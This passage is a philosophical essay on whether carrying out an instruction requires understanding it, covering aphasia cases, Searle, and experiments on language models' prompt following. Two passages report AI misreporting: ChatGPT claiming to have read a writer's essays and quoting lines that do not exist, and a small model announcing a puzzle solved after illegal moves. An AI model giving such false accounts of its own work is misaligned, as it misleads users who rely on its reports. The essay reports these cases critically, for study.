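| Estimating the result of a calculation | 0% | 100% |

IH had lost the meanings of most words, but Cappelletti and colleagues found that his conceptual knowledge of arithmetic was well preserved, and he could use money, tell the time and play the lottery. He is almost a real version of Boden's man, who forgets 99 per cent of his English and can still do his work. But because he still understood arithmetic, he isn't an example of execution without understanding, at least in these years.

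His zero for estimating is the most useful score here. He got it because he didn't understand from the instructions that the examiner wanted approximate answers. He could presumably have given them, since he could add and subtract almost perfectly. A zero is what we would expect from the weak premise.

In 1993 Diesfeldt reported a 75-year-old man with the same disease who no longer recognised written arithmetical signs. He could still retrieve the addition and subtraction facts for all the numbers from 1 to 9 and from 11 to 19, but he could no longer act on a written plus sign as an instruction, much as the clerk could not act on the request in Georgian.

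### Execution with no understanding at all

Most of these people knew which act each instruction called for. A counterexample to the weak premise would have to be someone who did not know this but still performed the act because of the instruction.

People who follow rules out of habit may still be able to think about them when they need to. Dneprov's narrator says that after two hours the delegates' calculations had become automatic, and that people chatted between numbers. But when the girl in front of him leaves, the rules don't cover who should get his numbers, so he decides to give them to the man on her left. A switch with a missing neighbour would have sent its signal nowhere.

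A patient who recites arithmetical facts is a better candidate. If "seven eights" prompts "fifty-six" the way the first line of a nursery rhyme prompts the second, the words may work by their sound alone, like the signs that trigger the drilled man's responses. But the patient presumably still realises that he has been asked a question and that a number will answer it. For a case with no understanding at all, we would have to find someone who had lost that knowledge too.

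Nobody is likely to find many such people, because a psychologist has to explain each test to the patient. A patient who understood no requests at all would usually do nothing the psychologist could score.

IH came closest, at his last examination in August 2000. He made no response when the examiners asked him to compare two numbers or to say which number comes next, although he had done both perfectly until March. Yet he still got 73 per cent of single-digit additions right. He could also still count dots without a mistake, which suggests that he had some grasp of number left, and not only remembered addition facts. He may have been silent only because he no longer understood what the examiners wanted him to compare, while a sum was so familiar to a former banker that it needed no explanation. In that case he still understood what he was supposed to do with a sum, and the weak premise stands.

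If the first reading is right, a defender of the weak premise could say that IH's memory produced the totals and that IH himself wasn't executing anything. This may be a natural reply, but the defender needs a reason for it other than IH's lack of understanding. Otherwise no patient could ever count against the premise, because no correct answer given without understanding would count as execution.

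## Code and requests as two kinds of instruction in a language model

Running a language model involves two kinds of instruction. When somebody types "Add 68 and 57 and answer in French" into a chatbot such as ChatGPT and it replies "cent vingt-cinq", a processor has executed billions of machine-code instructions, none of which refers to French. The typed request, or *prompt*, is also an instruction. Whether the model must understand the prompt is a separate question from whether the processor must understand the code.

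### From the prompt to the next word

A language model consists mainly of large tables of numbers called *weights*. Engineers set these numbers by running a training program rather than choosing each one. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and the program keeps adjusting the weights slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable.

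The code that uses the weights is comparatively short, and most of what it does is multiply and add. It handles a prompt like this:

1. It splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list.
2. For each token it looks up a row of weights, which gives a longer list of numbers called a *vector*.
3. It passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies them by more weights and mixes in numbers from earlier tokens, so the last vector comes to depend on "68", "57" and "French".
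4. From the last vector it calculates a score for every token in the list and turns the scores into probabilities.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again, until it picks a token that marks the end.

In the fourth step, a token with score *s* gets a probability in proportion to e to the power *s*, where e is about 2.718. The table gives invented scores for three possible first tokens and ignores all the others:

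| Token | Score after "answer in French" | Probability | Score after "answer in English" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cent | 6 | 86.7% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 125 | 4 | 11.7% | 4 | 11.8% |
| one | 2 | 1.6% | 6 | 87.6% |

Replacing "French" with "English" in the prompt changes the scores but not the code. The processor does the same multiplications with some of the numbers changed, whereas changing 0010 to 0011 in cell 1 of the toy machine connected different circuits. The prompt is therefore data to the processor, like the 68 in cell 4.

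A request to a language model can be both data and an instruction, as can the line of code that an interpreter works on. But somebody wrote the interpreter's routine for the plus sign, and an engineer can find it in the code, whereas nobody wrote a routine for "answer in French". If anything in the model corresponds to those words, it must be in the weights and in the vectors that the weights produce.

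The prompt does at least guide the model in the weak sense, as the toy machine's program guides its processor.

### What the processor's lack of understanding leaves open

The trace of the toy machine supports the claim that computers run code without understanding it. People often use this claim to dismiss the idea that a model understands its prompts, but the claim is about a processor and its machine code, while their conclusion is about a model and an English sentence. None of the clerk's nerve cells understands the word "add" either, and nobody concludes from this that the clerk doesn't understand it.

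A language model's code corresponds to the English rulebook in Searle's Chinese room, and the prompt corresponds to the slip of Chinese writing. Even if the man needed no understanding to follow the rulebook, we would still have to ask whether anything in the room understood the slip.

It doesn't follow that a model must understand its prompts. A programmer could write a short program that searches a prompt for two numbers and the phrase "in French", adds the numbers, and looks up the French words for the total. The program would execute a request for the sum in French just by matching characters. It would fail if the prompt asked for the answer "in the language of Molière", and it would wrongly answer in French if the prompt said "anything but in French". The programmer could add lines for cases like these, but only for the ones she thought of.

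### The argument from novelty

For this reason, the most informative requests are ones nobody prepared for. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, use such requests to argue that models can represent what a prompt asks for. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Zimmerman's group argues against a strong version of the idea, which holds that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a model produces.

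Ordinary prompts are a poor test of whether a model is following a request or predicting the text that usually comes after it, because both often produce the same words. The researchers therefore described made-up languages to several models, without giving examples, so that the correct output would look nothing like ordinary text.

A simpler prompt of this sort might be "Add 68 and 57, and write the answer in French with the words in reverse order and a *z* at the end of each." The correct response is "cinqz vingtz centz". A model that relied only on common sequences of French words would produce something closer to "cent vingt-cinq". The argument then runs:

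1. The model's output matches what a new instruction specifies more closely than chance would explain.
2. Familiar sequences of words would have led to a different output.
3. So something in the model represents what the instruction specifies.

As Zimmerman and colleagues put it, following a sufficiently new instruction "requires some representation of the instruction's content". They don't say that this representation resembles a human one, or that the models reason.

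To assess their argument, suppose the clerk who was given a request in Georgian has a phrasebook that pairs a hundred common Georgian requests with the right responses. He can execute any of the hundred by matching shapes. The phrasebook is useless if someone hands him, in Georgian, the request about reversed French. If he still wrote "cinqz vingtz centz", and did as well with the next ten unfamiliar requests, we would conclude that he had some other way of getting from the Georgian words to what they call for.

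### From success to representation

The other way needn't involve much, however. The toy machine also executes new combinations of familiar parts correctly on the first attempt, and "French", "reverse order" and "a *z* at the end" are familiar parts too. Step 3 may well be true of a model, but in this sense of "represents" it is also true of a machine that understands nothing.

English is a much less regular code, though. The toy machine's code for cell 5 always has the same shape, whereas people can ask for French in thousands of ways, and the word "French" also occurs in requests about French windows. A model that handles this variety has to recognize differently worded requests for French as alike and distinguish them from similar-looking phrases that mean something else. The mechanism it uses must therefore depend less directly on the shapes of the words than anything in the toy machine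 depends on the shape of its code.

Zimmerman's group says that we can't identify a model's underlying representation from a correct response, and that a wrong response may mean only that the model represented the rule but couldn't produce the right form. To find out more, we have to examine the model's vectors.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss what a researcher should look for. Their main example is a pattern that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic, and which seems to represent the Golden Gate Bridge:

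- The pattern is *sensitive* to the bridge. It becomes active when the bridge comes up, in several languages and even in pictures.
- It is *specific* to the bridge, since it is strongest only when the bridge is present and not for bridges in general.
- It has a *causal role*. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.
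- It can be *wrong*. Training selected the pattern because it helped the model to predict text about the bridge, so one can say that it has the function of representing the bridge and misfires when something else sets it off.

A researcher could test for a representation of the request for French in the same way, by looking for a pattern that is active whenever a prompt asks for French, however it is worded, but not when French merely comes up. Strengthening the pattern should make the model answer in French unasked, and suppressing it should make the model answer in English even when asked for French. These results would be better evidence for step 3 than any number of correct answers. The bridge example is weaker evidence, because representing something a prompt mentions isn't the same as representing what the prompt asks for.

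### From representation to understanding

To get from step 3 to a conclusion about understanding, Beckmann and Queloz assume that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has *conceptual* understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if it also connects these concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has *principled* understanding if it replaces many memorised facts with a compact mechanism that covers them all.

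Researchers have seen models switch from memorising examples to using a general method during training. For a long time a model gets only its training examples right, and then it suddenly does well on new ones, while its internal workings become simpler. A model with a compact mechanism for adding could give the total for a pair of numbers that wasn't in its training examples, whereas a model that had only memorised sums would have no basis for an answer.

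Beckmann and Queloz can deny that the toy machine's adder has principled understanding of arithmetic, even though its mechanism is about as compact as possible and covers every sum up to 255. Each of their levels of understanding builds on the one below, and the adder doesn't reach the first. It responds to one pattern for 68, whereas a model may connect "68", "sixty-eight" and "soixante-huit".

This is a reasonable answer, but it relies mostly on the first level. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience, or the ability to hold oneself to a standard, will say that a model could connect all three expressions without understanding any of them. The evidence about vectors can't settle that disagreement. It is more useful for showing that one request triggers a memorised response while another depends on a representation that covers many cases. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the same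 model contains both kinds of mechanism, so there may be no single answer for all prompts.

### Cappelen and Dever's observations

Two philosophers think we can establish that models understand without looking inside them at all. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start with what they regard as a simple observation. If you ask ChatGPT to plan a weekend in Paris, it understands the request and suggests what to do and in what order. It also answers questions, tells jokes and accepts corrections. They then connect understanding with other mental states:

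- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how their meanings combine.
- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore believes things.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and therefore has intentions and goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

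They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. In their view, each link need only be a sensible inference, not true by definition. For example, when we see somebody act, we suppose that she meant to. They exclude consciousness from their argument.

The argument depends almost entirely on whether we can observe that ChatGPT understood the request. Anyone can observe that it produced a plan for the weekend, but saying that it *understood the request* adds the comprehension premise, that it couldn't have produced the plan without understanding. Cappelen and Dever expect to be accused of begging the question. They point out that people are opaque too, and that we easily discover what other people think without examining their brains.

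That is true, but a good response isn't always enough even with people. The Georgian reader wrote 125 without being able to read the word "add", and anyone who concluded that she knew English would have been wrong, as another request or two would have shown. Cappelen and Dever can fairly say that ChatGPT, unlike her, responds sensibly to request after request. But then the range of its successes supports their first premise, and their case resembles the argument from novelty.

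They also warn against treating failures as proof that a system has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but we don't doubt that they think. Benny's answer of .07 showed only that he misunderstood decimals.

### "Just" a calculation

Cappelen and Dever have an effective reply to people who say that a model is *just* autocomplete or a great many multiplications. A model may be those things and also be something else. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars.

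The bill is a risky example for Cappelen and Dever, though, because a banknote is a standard example of something that depends on observers, as Searle pointed out in his argument about syntax. A sceptic could accept that a model's replies are more than multiplications but say that the rest comes from us. Their example of the mathematician John Conway is better, because although he could be described as a bag of mostly water, his ability to prove theorems didn't depend on how anybody regarded him.

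A more careful sceptic might say that the multiplications fully explain everything a model does, leaving nothing for understanding to explain. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything a model does" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

The sceptic can avoid this by saying that he wants to explain only the words on the screen, which both sides agree about. But an account of the clerk's nerve cells could, in principle, explain every word the clerk writes. If a complete lower-level explanation rules out understanding, the clerk doesn't understand his instructions either.

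### Hattiangadi and Schoubye on intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) hold a view close to the suspicion that the meaning comes from us. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

They support the first premise with a woman called Sita who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say her statement is false, although it would be true if "bat" meant what her listeners naturally take it to mean. So her intention seems to determine what she said. The intention needn't be a conscious plan. It may be just the way her concept of the animal leads her to use the word.

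If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out an English sentence, it would mean nothing, though a passer-by might read it as if it did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that we read a model's replies in the same way, supplying an "ersatz meaning" and often learning something by doing so.

This conclusion is about what models produce and doesn't by itself show that they can't understand what they receive. A prompt has a meaning even if the reply has none, because the person who wrote it meant something by it. It is also possible to understand a request without producing meaningful words, or to produce meaningful words without understanding them. A dog may fetch the right ball when told to, though it never speaks, and a photocopier produces meaningful pages without understanding them.

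The second premise does bear on prompts, because much of the case for it concerns what happens to the input. Asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita interprets the names, recalls which train goes there and says so. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model never interprets the question at all. They give several reasons:

- Splitting text into tokens discards information about which pieces have a meaning.
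- The letters "bat" get the same vector whether they stand for the animal or the equipment.
- The same kind of program can process proteins or brain scans, so a model has no way of telling that its numbers stand for words.
- A model learns only to predict tokens.

The point about "bat" holds for the second step of the trace but not the third. After a few layers, the vector for "bat" also contains information from the words before it, so it will usually differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The point about tokens proves little for a similar reason. The clerk's eyes also start with meaningless lines and curves, and he gets from these to words. Although the same kind of program can process proteins, training on proteins produces different weights.

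Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If the community's documents were otherwise identical to ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same replies as a model trained on ours. The model's replies therefore don't seem to depend on what the words mean.

This argument is convincing about reference. If "apple" refers to trains in English*, nothing in the documents reveals this, whereas the clerk would find out as soon as he asked somebody for an apple. But some requests call only for a piece of text, and the documents of both communities contain the same requests followed by the same replies. If speakers of English* usually do what others ask of them, "answer in French" calls for the same string of letters in both languages, whatever that string is about.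 So the example leaves open whether a model can grasp *which act* a prompt calls for, if we describe the act as writing certain words. The operator of Turing's paper machine also had to know that he should write "N–QB7", but he didn't need to know anything about knights.

### Meaning without a mind, and rules without a follower

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise. They think a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary English meanings, and that the chatbot needs no intentions, mind or understanding for this to be so. They discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked which ones to show a literary agent. It praised them, claimed to be reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written, but it hadn't retrieved any of the essays.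 Everybody called its claim false, and in doing so treated the sentence as meaningful.

If Stone and Stojnić are right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is mistaken, but this doesn't help Cappelen and Dever, because a meaningful reply would no longer be a sign of a mind. The conversation also shows why it is risky to judge from a reply whether a request was carried out, since ChatGPT produced what somebody who had carried it out might have written. But we can't infer that ChatGPT failed to understand the request, because a student who hasn't read the book may understand the essay question and still bluff.

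Another objection is that even if a model does whatever a prompt specifies, this could never amount to following the prompt. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that only the people in a conversation with a model can hold anyone to a standard or answer for a mistake. A more capable model wouldn't change this, because what matters is having a position in a human practice, and no performance can prove that a model has one.

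This resembles Bennett and Hacker's view of calculators, and it may be a good reason not to say that models follow prompts in the full sense. It is less helpful for deciding whether models must understand prompts to execute them, since two-year-olds understand requests before they can be held responsible for much.

### People as evolved instruction followers

Most adults can do a simple new task correctly the first time from instructions alone. Psychologists call this *rapid instructed task learning*. Macaques may need many rewarded attempts to learn which response goes with which picture. Kanzi, a bonobo, could carry out dozens of requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles", about what a human toddler can do.

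Kumar (2026) proposes in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* that evolution gave people a bias towards treating language as a guide to action, because those who could learn skills by being told had an advantage. He compares this with *instruction tuning*, a later stage of training in which a model learns from many examples of requests with suitable responses. Without this training, a model may continue "Add 68 and 57" with "Add 34 and 91", as if it were completing a page of exercises. After it, the model is much more likely to give the total, and it also does better on kinds of task that weren't among the examples.

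A language model without instruction tuning may already connect "add" with sums, since it can continue a worked example correctly, but it doesn't treat an instruction to add as a request. It is a little like a trainee clerk who accepts every rule about carrying but doesn't start the sum. Executing an instruction takes both some grasp of what it specifies and a readiness to act on it, a distinction the word "understand" tends to hide. Instruction tuning seems to supply mainly the readiness.

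Kumar offers a hypothesis but no new data. People and tuned models can both do a new task at the first attempt, but this doesn't show that they do it in the same way. Kumar also assumes that tuned models understand their instructions. He does suggest how to test the parallel. Disrupting part of a person's prefrontal cortex while she hears an instruction should make it harder for her to set up a new task, but shouldn't affect tasks she has practised. Researchers could also give the same unfamiliar tasks to people and tuned models and see how their mistakes differ.

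## Experiments that separate carrying out an instruction from understanding it

A chatbot that replies "125" to "Add 68 and 57" may only be continuing a familiar pattern, so experimenters change the instruction and see whether the response changes with it. There are four main ways to do this:

| Change | Example | Response that fits the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | "What do 57 and 68 come to?" | 125, as before |
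| Same words, new meaning | "Take 57 from 68" becomes "Take 68 from 57" | 11 becomes −11 |
| Instruction against habit | "In this question 'add' means 'multiply'. Add 68 and 57." | 3,876 |
| Defective instruction | "Add 68 and the number below", with nothing below | A question about the missing number |

A system can fail a test of understanding even if it understood the instruction. A clerk who is bad at multiplying may get a product wrong although he knows what to do, and a clerk in a hurry may skip a sentence of the instruction. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, call these a lack of competence and a lack of compliance. Passing isn't conclusive either, since a programmer could write a line of code for each example in the test. It helps to use many instructions and to give the same test to people.

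*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) gives two examples in which a small change of wording made a model fail. Both models wrote computer code from a function's name and a description in English. InCoder-6B wrote correct code from one description but failed when machine translation into another language and back changed the phrasing. CodeGen-16B-mono failed after a change to the function's name. Both models could write the code, so if the new versions kept the meaning, the models were responding at least partly to the wording. But these are single cases from older models, and they don't show how often this happens.

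### Good, misleading and irrelevant prompts

Many researchers assumed around 2021 that prompts helped models in the way that instructions help people. Webson and Pavlick tested this with a task in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" doesn't follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet." They put pairs of sentences into more than 30 templates of several kinds:

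- *Instructive* templates ask the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that…?"
- *Misleading* templates ask for something else, such as whether one sentence paraphrases the other or whether the text is sports news.
- *Irrelevant* templates contain a stray remark, for example about boiling bonito flakes for too long.
- *Null* templates contain only the two sentences.

The models were ALBERT, T5, GPT-3 and T0, an instruction-tuned version of T5, and they ranged from 235 million to 175 billion weights. Each model received some solved examples, up to 256 for the smaller ones. The models learned about as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones, whereas a person would presumably learn fastest from an instructive one. Misleading templates had less consistent effects. For example, the smaller T0 learned as fast from questions about paraphrase as from the right question,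 but more slowly from questions about sports news.

The choice of answer words made a much bigger difference. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 percentage points lower if it had to answer "no" when the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" when it didn't. T0 learned faster from an irrelevant question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper question with "cat" and "dog". People might stumble over a reversed "yes" and "no" too, so the ALBERT result looks more like habit than a failure to understand. But a person who understood the question would soon get used to "cat" and "dog", while many of the models still did poorly after 64 examples.

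Without any solved examples, T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most tasks, scored 78 per cent on an inference task both when the question in the template was "Are we justified in saying…?" and when it was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged their grammar would always have answered yes, which was the right answer to the inference question only 52.7 per cent of the time. T0++ had therefore carried out the inference task even when the template contained the grammar question instead.

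T0++ was competent at the task it did perform. Webson and Pavlick also doubt that the models simply ignored their prompts. If they had, all the templates would have worked equally well, but the null templates did much worse than the others. This rules out a model that ignores its prompt completely, but not one that registers the question about grammar and has a stronger tendency to answer the question about inference.

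### People given the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues tested this assumption on people recruited online. Each person saw one test item, got no feedback, and then answered a few control questions.

One irrelevant template expressed relief that Middle English got rid of most inflections. The earlier paper had called it "difficult to imagine" a person scoring 72 per cent with this template, but people scored 79 per cent, though the researchers had chosen easier sentences this time. T0++ scored 83 per cent and GPT-4 scored 75. Like the Georgian reader, the people had guessed what somebody probably wanted. So a model's success with an irrelevant prompt isn't evidence that it fails to understand prompts, because people who understand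 English do the same.

Misleading prompts did separate people from most of the models. In one item, they read that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and were then asked whether there were lots of similar words in "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is yes, but the sentence doesn't follow from the passage. The researchers chose all the misleading items so that the question as written and the question of whether the sentence follows had opposite answers. People usually answered the question as written, while T0++ and another tuned model, Flan-T5, often answered as if asked whether the sentence followed from the passage. GPT-3.5 did this less often.

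These errors are better evidence of a failure to understand than any result from the irrelevant condition. People did whichever task they were asked to do, but the models' answers often didn't depend on which task the prompt specified.

GPT-4 was closer to people overall, so the pattern from 2021 didn't hold for every later model. However, its results varied widely between prompts. When the template asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, but GPT-4 answered the inference question every time. Webson and colleagues couldn't explain why GPT-4 did better than the others, because too little was publicly known about how OpenAI had built it. They also point out that inference may be an unusually natural task to do with two sentences, so people might be worse at guessing a different hidden task.

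### Training without the instructions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) asked how much of the benefit of instruction tuning comes from the instructions themselves. They trained a 770-million-weight version of T5 on hundreds of tasks, each with a definition in English and some worked examples.

Kung and Peng then repeated the training with most of the instruction removed. They reduced the task definition to a list of the possible answers when a task had a fixed set of them, and deleted it when the task called for free text. On new tasks with definitions cut in the same way, the resulting model did almost as well as one trained and tested with full definitions. In another version, they kept the definitions but used worked examples with wrong answers in the right format. This made almost no difference as long as the model had no more than 50 training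 items per task.

Much of the improvement came from learning what an answer should look like. Before tuning, the model gave a permitted answer to 27 per cent of multiple-choice and similar questions. Training on one item per task raised this to 97 per cent. The share of correct answers rose from about 13 to 43 per cent, but picking a permitted answer at random would have scored 42.6 per cent. With 200 items per task, the model answered 52 per cent correctly, so it eventually learned something besides the format.

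The experiment shows that a model's score can rise after tuning without the model getting better at understanding instructions. The model may still have understood instructions to some extent before tuning, a possibility that Kung and Peng acknowledge but didn't study.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, 2024) reports that a model trained only on responses, without the requests that go with them, still follows instructions. A model trained on requests for poetry also responds appropriately to quite different requests, such as one for a recipe. Hewitt suggests that the model already connects instructions with responses before tuning, and that tuning brings this connection out.

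A new clerk could learn in much the same way from a file containing only the office's replies. He would learn what sort of letter the office sends and could then answer a new kind of enquiry, but only because he already knew how to read enquiries. If Hewitt is right about models, Kung and Peng's stripped definitions worked for a similar reason, and the fact that stripping them made little difference in training isn't evidence that the model lacks understanding.

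Kung and Peng also found some dependence on instructions. They tested Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights that others had already tuned, on free-text tasks. When they removed the definitions, its score for overlap with a reference answer fell from 44.4 to 34.8. They tested no larger model.

### Rules for invented languages

The invented languages behind the argument from novelty are a much harder test. Zimmerman and colleagues tried them on GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen. They tested Qwen with and without "thinking" (writing out intermediate steps before answering) and counted it as two models. They ran each of the five models 50 times on every rule.

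The simplest rules concerned letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". One prompt just asked for a story of about 20 sentences in English. A second listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story. A third gave the same list, described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. The table shows the median share of rare pairs among all the letter pairs in the output, after the researchers had removed material that wasn't part of the story:

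| Model | Ordinary prompt | Pairs listed only | Told to use the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.002 | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.006 | 0.71 |
| Qwen with thinking | 0 | 0.021 | 0.63 |

Telling the models to use the letter pairs had a far larger effect than just listing the pairs in the prompt. If the models had merely echoed unusual letters from the prompt, both would have worked about equally well. Listing the pairs did have a small effect, as it would on a person who had just been reading about "qw". The prompts differed in more than the role of the list, so the comparison doesn't perfectly keep the words the same while changing their meaning.

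A copying error also affected the prompts that only listed the pairs. The researchers had written three versions of each prompt to guard against quirks of phrasing, but two-thirds of the runs in this condition used one version and the rest used another. We can therefore be somewhat less sure that the result would hold under different wording, but it is hard to see how the error could explain a difference between 0.002 and 0.57.

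Llama hardly used the rare pairs even when the prompt told it to, and its output then wasn't reliably different from its output when the prompt only listed them. The researchers had chosen Llama as a base model, one without instruction tuning. It may therefore have been able to register the instruction but not ready to act on it, though its output alone can't show whether this was the case.

A second group of rules required an extra, irrelevant verb beside every main verb, marked with the ending "-qw". A model might write "the clerk walked strollqw home". A stricter version required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb and to feel random, which would rule out "stroll" but allow "boil". This goes against habit, because nearby verbs in English are usually related. Under the stricter rule, every model's verb pairs became less similar in meaning, but the models also marked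 fewer verbs correctly, so they followed one part of the instruction better and another part worse. People often do the same when they have to keep an extra requirement in mind, and it looks like a lapse in execution.

The hardest rules required translating between two invented languages. In one task, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark past, present and future in the first language, but future, past and present in the second. A model that copied "-qw" would turn a past event into a future one. The translation had to meet about fifteen such requirements at once. The other translation task, dan-1, had about seventeen, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. For example, "two" in the prompt had to become "2" in the answer.

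The researchers scored each translation against an answer key, from 0 for no shared sequences of characters to 1 for a perfect match. On dan-1, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with thinking sometimes produced the exact answer. A search of eight large collections of training text found no sign that the models had seen these rules before.

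By the argument from novelty, an exact answer to dan-1 is good evidence that the prompt's content governed the output. A score of 0 is much harder to interpret. OLMo used the rare letter pairs when told to, so it could act on an unfamiliar instruction. It may have failed to take in the rules of dan-1, or taken them in and lost track while applying them. A person given seventeen strange rules and no scrap paper would probably lose track too, and Qwen did far worse on this task with thinking switched off. But a person who failed could usually still explain what "-qw" meant. The study compares the models only with one another and with random strings, so it provides no human baseline.

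The results come from a preprint that covers the first part of the project, and the models were not the newest available in 2026. An older model's success still shows that at least one language model can act on a rule nobody had used before, but a newer model might succeed where an older one failed.

### Long procedures

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could carry out a procedure spelled out in the prompt. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method is to move everything except the largest disk to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the rest on top of it. The player moves each smaller stack the same way. Each extra disk doubles the number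 of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves.

The models they studied included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write out reasoning before they answer. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail with eight, which take 255. When the researchers added the method to the prompt, so that the models only had to execute it, the models still failed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that such models have a limited ability to follow logical steps.

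Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) interpret the result differently in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They argue that a model that makes dozens of correct moves evidently has the right plan, and that its eventual mistake is one of execution. Even a small chance of a mistake at each step makes failure likely over a long enough task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. It therefore succeeds half the time on tasks of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is about 69 steps if *p* is 0.99 and about 693 if *p* is 0.999.

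Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives these chances of a complete solution:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

A model's success rate can collapse when a few disks are added, even if its understanding of the method stays the same. The collapse alone therefore doesn't seem to prove that the model didn't understand the method. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either.

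A constant rate of slips doesn't explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. If it had been equally likely to slip at every move, the size of the puzzle shouldn't have mattered so early on. In a river-crossing puzzle, it went wrong after only about four moves of an eleven-move solution. That failure may have been in planning, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

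Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the models had nothing to plan. The prompt gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "table" is paired with 68 and "chair" with 57, a model given "table" and then "chair" should reply 68 and then 125. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, was more likely than not to have made an error.

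The models' accuracy at each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier totals in the conversation with their own and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier totals were right, which suggests that length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put in more wrong totals, even though a step counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total came before.

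This is a lapse in execution, but it differs from an ordinary slip. The instruction hadn't changed, and a run of wrong totals is no reason to add wrongly now. A clerk who noticed such totals would check them. The models instead tended to produce more wrong totals, as one might expect after training to predict how a text continues. Sinha and colleagues say that people usually get better at a task with practice, although they didn't test people on this one. The effect suggests that the habit of continuing a pattern interfered with following the instruction, and did so more often as errors accumulated. It doesn't show that the models had never understood what they were supposed to do.

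The effect disappeared in models that reason before answering, which could also carry out many more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps without writing out its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons first, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These figures are from 2025 and were already changing quickly, so they don't show the limits of what language models can do. They also don't measure understanding, since a pocket calculator could keep a running total for much longer than GPT-5.

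The kind of mistake a model makes and what it does next would be more informative. Benny's wrong answers about decimals pointed to a misunderstanding because they came from rules he could state. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a different sort of mistake, which a small model called Qwen3-4B made on a Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. By the paper's count, the model's first 22 moves were correct. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller, although the prompt prohibited this. It then made forty more moves, many of them impossible, and announced at move 63 that all the disks were on the third peg. Seven disks take at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six.

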